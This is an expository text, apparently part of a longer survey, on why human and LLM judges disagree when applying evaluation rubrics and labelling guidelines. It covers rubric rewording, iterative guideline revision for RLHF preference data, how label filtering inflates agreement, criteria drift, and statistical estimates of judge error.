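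He and colleagues asked seven people whether the revisions had substantially changed the meaning of the rules. For the revisions in the table, most said no. A simpler method prompted a model to rewrite a rule repeatedly and kept the version with the lowest entropy. Its revisions failed this check. One of them turned the rule about long-term risks to humanity into a demand that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting good behaviour. Readers who interpret rules differently can still agree on whether a response contains a song. He and colleagues acknowledge that lower entropy doesn't guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended.

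Another experiment in the same paper kept the rules unchanged but told judges how to read them. Five open-weight models applied the five rules that had divided them most, with and without a shared instruction such as "read narrowly". With no instruction, disagreement was at or near its highest for all five rules. Because an instruction can also create disagreement on cases where judges had agreed, He and colleagues subtracted the new disagreement from the disagreement removed. Most of the twelve reading instructions removed more disagreement than they created for a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only one did so for a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit. A single instruction on how to interpret a whole rubric could therefore easily help with some clauses and harm others.

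It is also possible to leave disputed clauses out. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, estimate how consistently judges can apply a clause as

(1 + outputs on which all judges agree) / (2 + all outputs)

and keep the clause if the result is at least 0.80. A clause with full agreement on 17 of 20 outputs scores 18/22, or 0.82, and stays. One with full agreement on 2 of 2 scores 0.75 and goes, because two outputs are too little evidence. The method needs at least three judges.

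On a set of legal tasks, this filter raised the LLM judges' kappa with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. The judges' verdicts did not change, but they matched people's more often on the clauses that remained. The correlation between a clause's consistency score and its agreement with people was only 0.127 on these tasks, so the filter must also have removed clauses that the judges applied correctly and kept some that they all got wrong. In one set of financial tasks, it kept only 286 of 624 clauses. If judges dispute a clause because it covers something important and difficult, such as whether legal advice is sound, a rubric without it will be more reliable but will measure less of what its author cared about.

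### Why the results differ

Sample size explains part of the apparent conflict. The experiment with legal documents used two judges and a few hundred documents, which was enough to rule out a large improvement from the guidelines but not a modest one. A gain of about 0.07, like the one on SummEval, is well within the range it couldn't exclude.

The content of the edit matters more than its length. Settling an open question in any way can make judges agree with each other, but it brings them closer to people only if it matches how those people settled the question. Examples chosen by someone who knows the rubric's purpose provide some information about that. A model given only the rubric and the judges' disagreements has to guess, and it has to make many more guesses if it is also asked to elaborate.

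How much disagreement rewording can remove also depends on the judges. The twelve readers in the study by He and colleagues were the same model with different reading instructions, so nearly all their disagreement was about interpretation, and rewording could remove almost all of it. Two students reading hundreds of legal documents also differ in attention, patience and background knowledge. They also have to remember five pages of guidelines, while an LLM judge receives the whole rubric again with every output.

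The starting level of agreement limits the gain but doesn't predict it. He and colleagues worked on the five most disputed of 56 rules, which left a lot of room for improvement. But HealthBench had the lowest starting agreement of Han and Kim's three datasets and showed no gain, because the edits affected so few of its items. An LLM judge's agreement with people also depends on how much people agree with each other. In Huynh and colleagues' instruction-following data, GPT-4o's tau with the average human score was 0.792 on outputs where all three annotators had given the same score, 0.559 where two had, and 0.220 where all three differed. When people are that divided, a better rubric can't make the LLM judge agree with all of them.

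## Revising labelling guidelines round by round

Han and Kim rewrote each disputed clause once, but people who write guidelines for labellers usually revise them several times, because each new batch of outputs contains cases the existing rules don't cover. Much of this labelling produces the ratings and preferences used to train reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

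Several labellers first judge the same pilot batch separately, and the organisers measure how often they agree. The labellers then discuss the items they disagreed on, the organisers add a rule or an example to the guidelines, and the labellers judge a new batch. This repeats until agreement reaches a threshold, and then the main labelling begins.

Projects choose different agreement thresholds. Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021), in *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, give a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8 as an example. *What About Emotions?* (2025), a study of emotions in app reviews, required a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. After each batch, the researchers also tabulated which emotions each pair of labellers confused. Such a table can show that two labellers differ mainly over, say, annoyance and disappointment, which one new rule might fix.

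Low agreement between labellers doesn't always call for new guidelines. Van Miltenburg and colleagues list unclear guidelines, ambiguous data and unreliable labellers as possible causes. The organisers can revise the guidelines, have someone settle the disagreements, or reject a labeller's work. Many projects do several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

### Early preference data

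OpenAI used a version of this loop when it trained models to summarise. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few hired labellers, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. Those labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The labellers had evidently learned the task about as well as the researchers, but about a quarter of the verdicts still differed.

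*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the labelling instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, kept changing as the researchers worked out what they wanted to measure. Labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeller could therefore correctly prefer one of two responses in training and the other in evaluation.

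In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. If both options in a comparison are equally likely to win, that is a kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.54 for the labellers in the summary project. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because open-ended conversations are also harder to compare than summaries of the same text.

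### Clearer rules and fewer labels

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe how NVIDIA and its labelling vendor, Scale AI, clarified their guidelines during the project. About 1,000 people rated chatbot responses on five-point scales. The clarifications covered edge cases, such as whether coherence includes consistency with earlier turns of the conversation, and how to rate helpfulness when the request itself is unclear. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose for every quality:

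| Quality | First ratings | After improvements | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

The "improvements" included changes to how ratings were collected and filtered, as well as clearer rules. Three people rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. The organisers then kept the three ratings that agreed most closely. The vendor also removed ratings from people it considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with others. For the last column, the team dropped about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness ratings were still more than 2 points apart. In total, the dataset excluded about half of the ratings.

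Keeping only the ratings that agree best can produce high agreement even when the ratings are random. Suppose five people each toss a coin to decide whether an answer is acceptable. At least three of them must get the same result, so keeping the three most similar verdicts for each answer gives perfect agreement, with a kappa of 1 across many answers. The effect on HelpSteer2 was smaller because the scales had five points and only about a fifth of the samples received extra ratings.

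Selecting among existing labels can raise agreement substantially without any new guidelines. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up dataset, had labellers choose between two responses on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The weighted kappa of the raw choices was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept the three most similar choices for each pair and dropped pairs where those three were more than 2 points apart. Also removing pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. This filtering raised agreement more than all the changes to HelpSteer2 did.

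This probably also helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.389 in HelpSteer2. Their figure seems to include labels that the filtering removed, since they used about 12,000 pairs with up to five labellers each, while the released dataset has 10,681 pairs and three ratings per response. They also measured agreement on preferences between responses instead of scores for single responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA's larger successor, reports kappas above 0.8 for every part of the dataset. These probably describe filtered labels too, since the paper compares them with the filtered 0.878.

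Filtering can still make sense for training a reward model. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large differences between ratings can come from personal preference as well as from misunderstanding. Filtering removes both kinds of difference, so the remaining agreement shows little about how clear the guidelines are.

### Refining a policy with a language model

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a loop in which a language model does the pilot labelling. Policy experts first label a small "golden set" of examples according to a written policy. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguities in the policy and clarify it. GPT-4 then labels the set again, and the cycle repeats until the experts are satisfied. According to OpenAI, this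 cuts the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours.

The experts know the policy's purpose, so agreement with their labels is better evidence of the intended reading than agreement between two labellers. GPT-4 also carries over no practice or memory from the previous round. But a revised policy may fit the golden set and not work well on other examples, since the experts use that set both to write the clarification and to test it.

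The model can also be wrong about a clear rule. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reports that GPT-4 moderated about as well as lightly trained people, while well-trained moderators did better in every area tested. If experts treat each of the model's mistakes as a sign that the rule is ambiguous, they will gradually adapt the policy to one model's weaknesses. The model's explanations may not reveal which mistakes come from the model rather than the rule, since a model's account of its reasoning is unreliable.

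The experts' labels can also go out of date, because the published cycle repeats GPT-4's labelling and the revision of the policy but not the experts' labelling. If a clarification changes what the policy forbids, some of the experts' labels will still follow the old policy. GPT-4 could then apply the new policy correctly and seem to have made an error.

### Agreement inside a group and outside it

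Labellers who discuss their disagreements every round may come to agree because of those discussions, even if the written guidelines account for little of their agreement. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, tested this with six pairs of researchers. Each pair rated chatbot replies for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, starting from the same one-line definitions. After each batch of 50 replies, each pair had half an hour to settle its disagreements. The target was an average kappa of 0.7.

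Two pairs re-rated the same 50 replies in a new order after each discussion, and moved to new replies only when they reached the target. Both pairs reached it, but their agreement fell when they started the second batch. The other four pairs got new replies after every discussion, and none of them reached 0.7. The comparison is rough because there were so few pairs, but it suggests that much of the agreement on a familiar batch comes from raters remembering what they decided about particular replies.

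The pairs also defined the same criteria differently. One pair measured information content by how specific a reply was, and another by its length and factual accuracy. Two pairs gave a low humanlikeness score to a reply that repeated the user's words, while two others ignored what the user had said and so could give the same reply a high score.

Crowdworkers then rated 400 replies using the finished guidelines. These are the average kappas for the four pairs that had always moved on to new replies:

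| Quality | Workers with the same guidelines | Workers with different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Information content | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Workers agreed more when they had read the same version of the guidelines, so the guidelines did influence them. For humanlikeness in particular, they agreed partly because they adopted one pair's answer to a question that another pair had answered differently. Every worker had reached a kappa above 0.7 with the researchers on a trial batch, but workers with the same guidelines agreed with each other much less.

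*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) uses a similar loop to write guidelines for LLM judges. Three research assistants label a sample, discuss their disagreements and relabel it until they reach a set level of agreement. They repeat this with new samples until they reach that level the first time they label one, so that they can't pass by remembering their discussions. Each assistant then drafts guidelines, and together they merge the drafts.

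Cheng and colleagues tested the refined guidelines by giving GPT-4o either those or "one-shot" guidelines adapted from earlier research. In six tasks, such as sorting business proposals and identifying the intent of customer-service messages, the refined guidelines raised the kappa between GPT-4o's labels and the assistants' labels by 0.1 to 0.5.

But the assistants had produced those labels under the refined guidelines. Suppose they had decided that a polite request for a refund counts as a complaint. A model given the one-shot guidelines might follow them correctly, label the request a command, and still be marked wrong. The experiment shows that the refined guidelines convey the assistants' decisions to a model better than the one-shot guidelines do. That is valuable if those decisions match what the researchers want to measure, but the gain would look the same if the assistants had settled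 on a poor definition.

Cheng and colleagues are aware that agreement with human labels isn't the same as accuracy, and they relate the two with a formula:

R = aT + b + J

R is how often the model matches the human label, and T is how often it matches the truth. The constants a and b depend on the human error rate and the number of possible labels. J is the extra agreement that arises when the model and the human labellers give the same label, right or wrong, more often than they would if their errors were independent.

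With two labels and a human error rate of 10%, a is 0.8 and b is 0.1. A model that is right 70% of the time will match the human labels 66% of the time if its errors are independent of theirs. If agreement rises to 74%, the model's accuracy may have risen to 80%, or it may still be 70% with the model making more of the same mistakes as the human labellers.

Cheng and colleagues expect clearer guidelines to reduce shared mistakes. That is reasonable for mistakes caused by confusion, but a wrong decision written into the guidelines would increase shared mistakes, because the model would repeat it. Their check for shared mistakes treats labels on which all three assistants agreed as almost certainly true, so it can't detect a misreading that all three share.

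They also gave the refined guidelines to three other research assistants who hadn't taken part in the discussions. When identifying the intent of customer-service messages, the assistants who had developed the guidelines had an average kappa of 0.61 with each other, while the newcomers had only 0.23. The original group agreed with each other more than the newcomers did on all six tasks. Much of what the original group had learned was therefore either missing from the written guidelines or not picked up by people who only read them. Giving the one-shot guidelines to another group of newcomers would have shown how much the written revisions helped.

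On the same task, most of the LLM judges agreed more with the newcomers than with the original group. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models and newcomers make the same mistakes. But some of those apparent mistakes may be sensible readings of the text by judges who didn't know the unwritten rules.

### Why agreement rises from round to round

Projects usually cite a chart of agreement over successive rounds as evidence that their guidelines improved. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) documents one example unusually well. Three students judged whether tweets about Covid-19 and immigration contained enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. They worked through four sets of 36 to 40 tweets and met after each set.

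In the first set, the students hardly agreed, with an alpha of 0.018. For the second, they had to break each argument into premises and a conclusion, and agreement improved. For the third, the guidelines defined which subjects counted as controversial, with examples for each subtopic, and alpha reached 0.454. In the fourth set, it fell to 0.310.

Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the fall to Annotator 1, whose work got worse in streaks, especially towards the end of a set, and whom they later excluded from the main labelling. But in the fourth set, Annotators 1 and 3 had a kappa of 0.746. Alpha for three people is roughly the average of the three pairwise kappas, so the other two pairs, which both include Annotator 2, must have averaged only about 0.1. Annotator 1 may well have been unreliable overall, but on these figures Annotator 2 was the one who disagreed with the others in the fourth set.

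The fall of 0.144 between two sets could easily be chance. By the approximation used for the legal documents, kappa for two people and 40 tweets has a standard error of about 0.15, and having three people reduces this somewhat. The rise from 0.018 to 0.454 is too large to dismiss as chance. The new rules are a plausible cause, since agreement rose after each of them, but other things also changed between the sets.

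Each set contained new tweets, so some sets may have been easier, and the students also got more practice. Practice doesn't always increase agreement, and it barely changed alpha in the study of social influence techniques. But agreement can rise a lot while the labelling scheme stays the same. In *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (2024), alpha for grouping utterances into units rose from between 0.48 and 0.70 in the first round to 0.93 in the last, using a scheme from 2018 throughout. After a later major revision of the guidelines, the highest alpha was 0.85. The rise came before that revision, so it must have had another cause, such as practice, easier dialogues or smaller changes to the instructions.

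Agreement also rises when a labeller who disagrees with the others leaves. If Annotator 2 had left before the fourth set of tweets, agreement would have been 0.746 instead of 0.310, with the same guidelines and the same verdicts from the other two. For the full collection of 1,482 tweets, Pastor and Oostdijk report an alpha of 0.516, but by then they had tried out new labellers and selected the best. We therefore can't tell how much of the increase from 0.454, if any, came from the final edits to the guidelines.

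Discussion can have a similar effect without anyone leaving. If Ben always gives way to Anna in meetings, he will learn to predict her verdicts, and their agreement will rise even if the guidelines stay the same, whether or not Anna has understood the task.

A project that stops when agreement looks good will tend to stop on a lucky batch. Suppose two labellers have a true kappa of 0.65 that never improves, and the project stops once they score above 0.70. Lee and colleagues estimated that a kappa from 50 items has a 95% interval of about ±0.1, or a standard error of about 0.05. The pair has a 16% chance of scoring above 0.70 on any one batch of that size, and a 58% chance (1 − 0.84<sup>5</sup>) of doing so at least once in five batches. If they do, the last point on their chart will be above the threshold, and readers will probably credit the latest revision of the guidelines.

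Labelling another batch after the last revision to the guidelines gives a fairer estimate of agreement. For *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators sorted statements from supportive conversations into nine categories related to psychological defences. They met and updated the guidelines after each of four rounds, and their kappas were 0.496, 0.426, 0.642 and 0.667. On the full set of 200 conversations, kappa was 0.639, so most of the improvement lasted. But in this stage both annotators saw suggestions from an automatic system, which may have drawn them towards the same labels.

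### Records that separate the causes

Most projects could learn more from revising their guidelines if they kept better records. The table lists the records and the comparison needed to test each alternative explanation for a rise.

| Possible cause | What to record | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Easier items | The source of each item and how the organisers chose it | Batches drawn at random from a single pool |
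| Practice | Who gave each label, when, and how many items they had judged before | New and experienced labellers using the same guidelines |
| Weak labellers leaving | All labels, including those from people who left | Every round again, using only the people who stayed |
| One person's view spreading | Separate verdicts before each meeting, and notes or a recording of it | People who attended the meetings and people who only read the guidelines |
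| Stopping on a lucky batch | The threshold, the maximum number of rounds and every result | The last pilot batch and a new batch labelled after stopping |

Lee and colleagues recorded and transcribed every discussion, which let them trace the different scores for information content to particular decisions. Detailed notes would do if recording isn't possible. Each label should also include the version number of the guidelines the labeller used, since a date alone may not show whether they had read the latest change.

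These records can rule out some explanations, but measuring the effect of the text requires an experiment. At the end of the project, the organisers can recruit new labellers and randomly give them either the first or the final version of the guidelines. Both groups judge the same items, which nobody used in writing the guidelines. The new labellers haven't practised the task or attended any meetings, so a difference between the groups comes from the text or from chance. Running the experiment with LLM judges is cheaper. Either way, the organisers still need to check separately whether the judgements match what the guidelines were intended to mean.

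### When people change their criteria

Revising guidelines can also change what the person in charge wants. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this *criteria drift*. In the study, nine practitioners who build software with language models used a tool called EvalGen to write automatic checks. In their example task, a model picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners chose criteria, graded outputs thumbs up or down, and looked at which checks matched their grades.

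Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants, for example, first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun. After seeing how often outputs broke this rule slightly, they wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns. Another participant hadn't considered whether the model could return "Nike" when the tweet contained "#Nike" until an output did so.

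Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but discovered their criteria by grading. Several wanted to go back and change earlier grades. One instead twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought was fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades. That makes the labels look more reliable while moving them further from what the person wants.

Criteria drift differs from clarification because the intent changes. If Anna always wanted "most" and wrote "all" by mistake, her new rule corrects the wording. If she wanted "all" when she started and changed her mind later, her early verdicts were right at the time but don't match the current guidelines.

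Suppose Anna grades 100 outputs, and in 20 of them, most but not all of the items are proper nouns. She grades the first 40 outputs under a strict rule that every item must be a proper noun, and fails 8 for this reason. She then relaxes the rule to require only that most items are proper nouns, and passes the 12 similar outputs among the remaining 60. If Ben grades all 100 under the relaxed rule, he and Anna will disagree on the 8 outputs she failed, even if neither makes a mistake. Counting these disagreements as judge error would blame Anna for following the rule she had at the time.

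The remedy is to re-judge the labels that the change could affect, which the version numbers make easy to find. These are the old failures if a rule became more lenient, and the old passes if a rule became stricter or a criterion was added. However, Anna failed some outputs by mistake and passed others by mistake. Re-judging only the failures corrects the first kind of mistake but not the second, so the pass rate rises by more than the new rule justifies. Re-judging a random sample of the old passes as well shows how large this effect is.

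The participants' criteria might not have settled even with more time. *Who Validates the Validators?* argues that criteria depend partly on the outputs people have seen, so a new model or prompt can make the criteria drift again. A project that replaces its model may therefore need to re-judge old labels even if nobody has edited the guidelines, because labellers may now interpret them differently.

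## What the remaining disagreement says about judge error

If every disagreement that remains after a clarification were due to a mistake, researchers could estimate judges' error rate without an answer key. The calculation is short, but it needs assumptions that real judges rarely meet. Researchers who have reviewed disputed verdicts one by one have also reached quite different conclusions about what causes the disagreements.

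### The simplest estimate

Suppose Anna and Ben decide whether answers are acceptable. After a clarification they read the rubric in the same way, and each gives a wrong verdict on a share *e* of the answers, independently of the other. As in the earlier example with 10% error rates, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so their residual disagreement is

R = 2e(1 − e)

Solving for e gives

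e = (1 − √(1 − 2R)) / 2

If they still disagree on 18% of answers, 1 − 2R is 0.64, its square root is 0.8, and e is 10%. (Mathematically, 90% is also a solution, but judges who were wrong that often would have misunderstood the task.)

The disagreement before the clarification then shows how often judges had read the rubric differently. Suppose many pairs of judges like Anna and Ben disagreed on 29.5% of answers at first, and that different readings always call for opposite verdicts. Two judges with different readings disagree if both follow their own reading correctly, and also if both slip. They agree only when exactly one slips, which happens 18% of the time, so they disagree 82% of the time. If *m* is the share of judge pairs with different readings, the original disagreement is

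D = m(1 − R) + (1 − m)R = R + m(1 − 2R)

and therefore

m = (D − R) / (1 − 2R) = (0.295 − 0.18) / 0.64 = 0.18

It is a coincidence that this matches the residual disagreement of 18%.

| Before the clarification | Share of judge pairs | How often they disagree | Contribution to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different readings | 18% | 82% | 14.7 points |
| Same reading | 82% | 18% | 14.8 points |
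| All pairs | 100% | | 29.5 points |

The clarification lowered disagreement by only 11.5 points, although 18% of pairs had started with different readings. Judges in those pairs still made mistakes after adopting the same reading, so their disagreement rate fell from 82% to 18%. These pairs had produced half of the original disagreements, but the clarification removed only 39% of the total, so the drop understates the full effect of ambiguity.

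### How the estimate fails

Any ambiguity left after the clarification makes judges look less accurate than they are. Suppose Anna and Ben are each wrong only 5% of the time, so they would disagree on 9.5% of answers if they always read the rubric the same way. If they still read it differently on 10.5% of answers, their disagreement rate is 0.095 + 0.105 × 0.81, or 18%. The formula again gives an error rate of 10%, twice the true rate.

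Errors that judges make together have the opposite effect. When two judges share a reading of a yes-or-no question, every disagreement contains one wrong verdict and every joint error contains two. Their average error rate is therefore exactly

R/2 + c

where *c* is the share of answers that both get wrong. This holds even if one judge is much better than the other. With 18% disagreement, the average error rate is 9% plus c. Independent errors would make c equal to 1%. If Anna and Ben both fall for a confident tone and are wrong together on 11% of answers, their true error rate is 20%. Residual disagreement can thus give a lower limit on judge error, as long as no ambiguity remains, but it gives no useful upper limit.

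A small puzzle shows how large this effect can be. In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2012) asked eleven specialists in legal document review to pick out, without a ruler, which of 25 printed letter T's were taller than they were wide. Height and width always differed by more than 5%, so every T had a correct answer. Two specialists picked none. They agreed perfectly, so the formula would give an error rate of zero, but each was wrong on 36% of the T's. Across all pairs of specialists, the average disagreement was 32.9%, from which the formula gives an error rate of 20.7%. The actual error rate was 24.7%.

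Items of unequal difficulty also distort the estimate. In the earlier version where Anna and Ben never err on 80% of answers and guess on the rest, each is wrong 10% of the time. They disagree on half of the answers where they guess, or 10% of the total, and from this the formula gives an error rate of 5.3%. Their guesses are independent, but they guess on the same hard answers, so they are both wrong more often than the formula assumes.

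The person who set the task can partly remedy this by checking some answers on which the judges agree. If the shared verdict is wrong for 2 in 100 of those, c is about 0.82 × 0.02, or 1.6%, and the error rate is 10.6%. The same person also needs to check whether each disputed answer has only one defensible verdict.

### Re-examining overturned verdicts

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, examined disputed verdicts in this way. They used documents from the 2009 Legal Track of TREC, the evaluation series that Webber also drew on. Law students and contract lawyers had judged about 49,000 documents against seven mock requests from a lawsuit, each with guidelines written by a senior lawyer. Participating teams could appeal verdicts to the senior lawyer for that request. They appealed 2,976 verdicts, and the senior lawyers overturned 2,652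 of them (89%).

Grossman and Cormack took up to 50 overturned verdicts in each direction for each request, for a total of 623 documents. One of them compared each document with the request and the written guidelines, and judged it clearly relevant, clearly not relevant, or arguable, meaning that informed, reasonable people might disagree. They had expected most of the documents to be arguable.

| Senior lawyer's verdict | Lawyer clearly right | Arguable | Lawyer clearly wrong |
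|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Not relevant | 89% | 3% | 8% |

The first assessor was wrong in nearly 90% of cases, and the senior lawyer was wrong in about 6%. About 5% were arguable. Many of the errors were basic. One request was for anything about destroying documents, and a contract lawyer had rejected an email whose writer planned to be shredding until 11 a.m. Another assessor had accepted an email that used "rip it to shreds" as a figure of speech. Longer guidelines would probably not prevent mistakes like these, which fits Webber's result. The arguable cases involved questions of interpretation, such as whether deleting redundant copies of a list counts as destruction.

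The sample wasn't representative of all the documents. TREC had favoured documents on which the teams gave conflicting answers, the teams then chose which verdicts to appeal, and Grossman and Cormack looked only at successful appeals. They point out that each step concentrates controversial documents, so the results can't be used as error rates for the whole collection. The last step may also have removed some arguable cases, because a senior lawyer who found a document arguable might well have let the first verdict stand. But only 324 appeals failed, and even if all of them concerned arguable documents, such documents would account for only about 15% of all appeals.

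It matters more who decided that a case was clear. Grossman was the senior lawyer for the request about destroying documents, and both authors took part in the 2009 evaluation. They acknowledge that they were not independent of it, and they released the documents so that others could check. They also don't describe the main review as blind, and a reviewer who knows that an expert overturned a verdict may find it easier to see why the expert was right.

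A smaller test shows how hard it is to recognise an arguable document. Cormack did the review for Grossman's own request, and he thought one of her verdicts was clearly wrong and nine were arguable. She then judged the ten documents again, in random order and without seeing the earlier verdicts. She repeated her verdict on five, reversed it on three, and called two arguable. These results don't show how often she contradicts herself in general, because these were the ten most contested documents out of 100, and "arguable" hadn't been an option the first time. But she and Cormack agreed that a document was arguable in only one of the ten cases. If two experts differ that much on which documents are arguable, the 5% figure is fairly uncertain.

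After reconsidering their verdicts together, Webber's students still differed from the official ones on about one document in six. This is a further reason for caution about Grossman and Cormack's claim that careful reconsideration with the guidelines can identify the errors. Some verdicts that look clear to an experienced lawyer may depend on knowledge that isn't in the guidelines.

### Asking judges to review their own labels

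Judges can also check their own judgments for mistakes. The second round of *VariErr NLI* took place at least a month after the first. The four annotators saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names and decided whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error in the dataset if the annotators who gave it reject all of their own explanations for it.

One item produced both a clear mistake and a label that the annotators still disagreed about after review. Its first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and its second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator misread the price as five dollars and marked the second sentence as true, but all four annotators rejected that label on review. Another marked it as false because the text says cents, not dollars. That annotator later withdrew the label,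 but two others still found it reasonable.

Overall, annotators rejected 11.4% of their own explanations, and 17.2% did not convince a majority of the other three annotators. The next table shows how agreement changes without these labels.

| Labels kept | Krippendorff's alpha | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those their own annotators still accepted | 0.50 | 1.50 |
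| Those most colleagues accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Nobody relabelled anything between these rows. Dropping labels that most colleagues reject is almost certain to raise agreement, as with the filtering in HelpSteer2, so the 0.69 figure doesn't show that those labels were wrong. The rise from 0.35 to 0.50 is better evidence of error because the annotators withdrew their own labels. But they had just read their colleagues' reasons, and some may have deferred to the majority.

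After the annotators withdrew what they considered mistakes, items still had an average of 1.5 labels. This is more variation than in most datasets, because the items came from a collection whose earlier annotators had already disagreed. The annotators often disagreed about whether "neutral", the label used when the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, was a mistake. Of the 153 explanations for "neutral" that either the annotator who wrote them or the other annotators rejected, the writer still stood by 92.

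Using a statistical model of these reviews, Chew and colleagues estimated that a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels, while one a standard deviation stricter rejected 21% and one a standard deviation more lenient rejected 2%. Rejection rates varied almost not at all between items. They interpret this as evidence that stable differences between people matter more than item difficulty. The differences may also reflect how willing people are to admit mistakes, in which case self-review is a poor measure of how many they make. With only four annotators, one unusual person could account for much of the variation.

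Chew and colleagues modeled how annotators judged each other's labels. Whether a judge accepted a label depended strongly on the judge and the item, but hardly at all on who had written it. If one annotator had been much more careless than the rest, acceptance should have depended more on who wrote the label. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's labels more readily than other pairs did. The researchers warn that such pairs may share a rule of thumb or similar training, and that the pattern doesn't prove that both sides have a valid interpretation.

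### What explains disagreement between physicians

The HealthBench data come from many more judges, and the differences between them look smaller. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed the variation in 186 physicians' verdicts. The physician's general strictness explained 2.4% of it, the criterion explained 15.8%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points, so removing bad judges would do very little to reduce disagreement here.

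The criterion affected whether an answer passed but accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Criteria with more evaluative wording drew slightly more disagreement. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a significant difference. A model using features such as answer length predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance, and models based on the meaning of the text did no better than chance.

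Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed more on conversations with gaps or ambiguous phrasing. They also disagreed on 35.3% of cases labelled as having too little context, compared with 25.8% of those with enough. This suggests that filling in the missing facts would reduce disagreement, although nobody tested this by adding the facts and asking the physicians to judge again.

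Applying the simple formula to the 13.2% disagreement on conversations without any such uncertainty gives an error rate of 7.1%. Some of that disagreement may come from ambiguity in the rubric, since a criterion can be unclear even when the conversation is clear. If physicians made the same mistakes, the true error rate would be higher. Since 94% of cases had exactly two physicians, there was usually no majority to suggest which of them was wrong when they disagreed.

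One result suggests that physicians do differ in consistent ways. When Borgohain and Mariathas adjusted their analysis to let each physician apply each criterion differently, about half of the variation they had attributed to the criteria shifted to these individual differences. That would be around 8% of the total variation, more than three times the share for general strictness. Two physicians may be equally strict overall and still disagree consistently about, for example, when an answer should tell someone to seek emergency care.

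Most of the variation remains unexplained. It could come from passing lapses or from considered opinions about particular answers. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that lapses might account for 20% to 40% of it, but this is a guess based on a different task, in which pathologists confirmed their own earlier reading of atypical biopsies only 53% of the time.

### Three readings of residual disagreement

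Disagreement that remains after a clarification can come from mistakes, from vagueness that no wording can remove, or from judges who have different values or no settled preference. Each cause should produce a different pattern when a judge repeats the task or hears the other side.

| Cause | Same judge, same instructions, asked again | After reading the other judge's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Often gives the correct verdict | Usually withdraws the wrong verdict |
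| Vagueness | May switch on borderline items | Accepts that both verdicts are reasonable |
| Different values | Repeats the verdict | Understands the reasons but keeps the verdict |
| No settled preference | Switches for no clear reason | May be persuaded either way |

Some mistakes don't fit these tendencies. A judge who lacks relevant knowledge will make the same error every time, and a stubborn judge won't withdraw it.

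The evidence that disagreement comes from judge error is strongest when someone can check the facts. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) paid three crowdworkers, who knew basketball and had passed a qualifying test, to mark factual errors in 21 machine-written basketball reports. The three disagreed on 181 of the 418 errors counted, and in 117 of those cases one worker hadn't marked anything. Thomson and Reiter inspected these omissions and concluded that most were errors the worker had missed. Their count leaves out anything that only one worker noticed, so the true number of misses was probably higher.

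Vague language also caused disagreement in the same project. Some annotators took a team's "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two, so they disagreed about whether a sentence was true. Thomson and Reiter tried adding a glossary but dropped it, because it made the task more complicated and people who thought they knew the word might not look it up. Defining the term could have settled the question, but the definition didn't reach the annotators who needed it.

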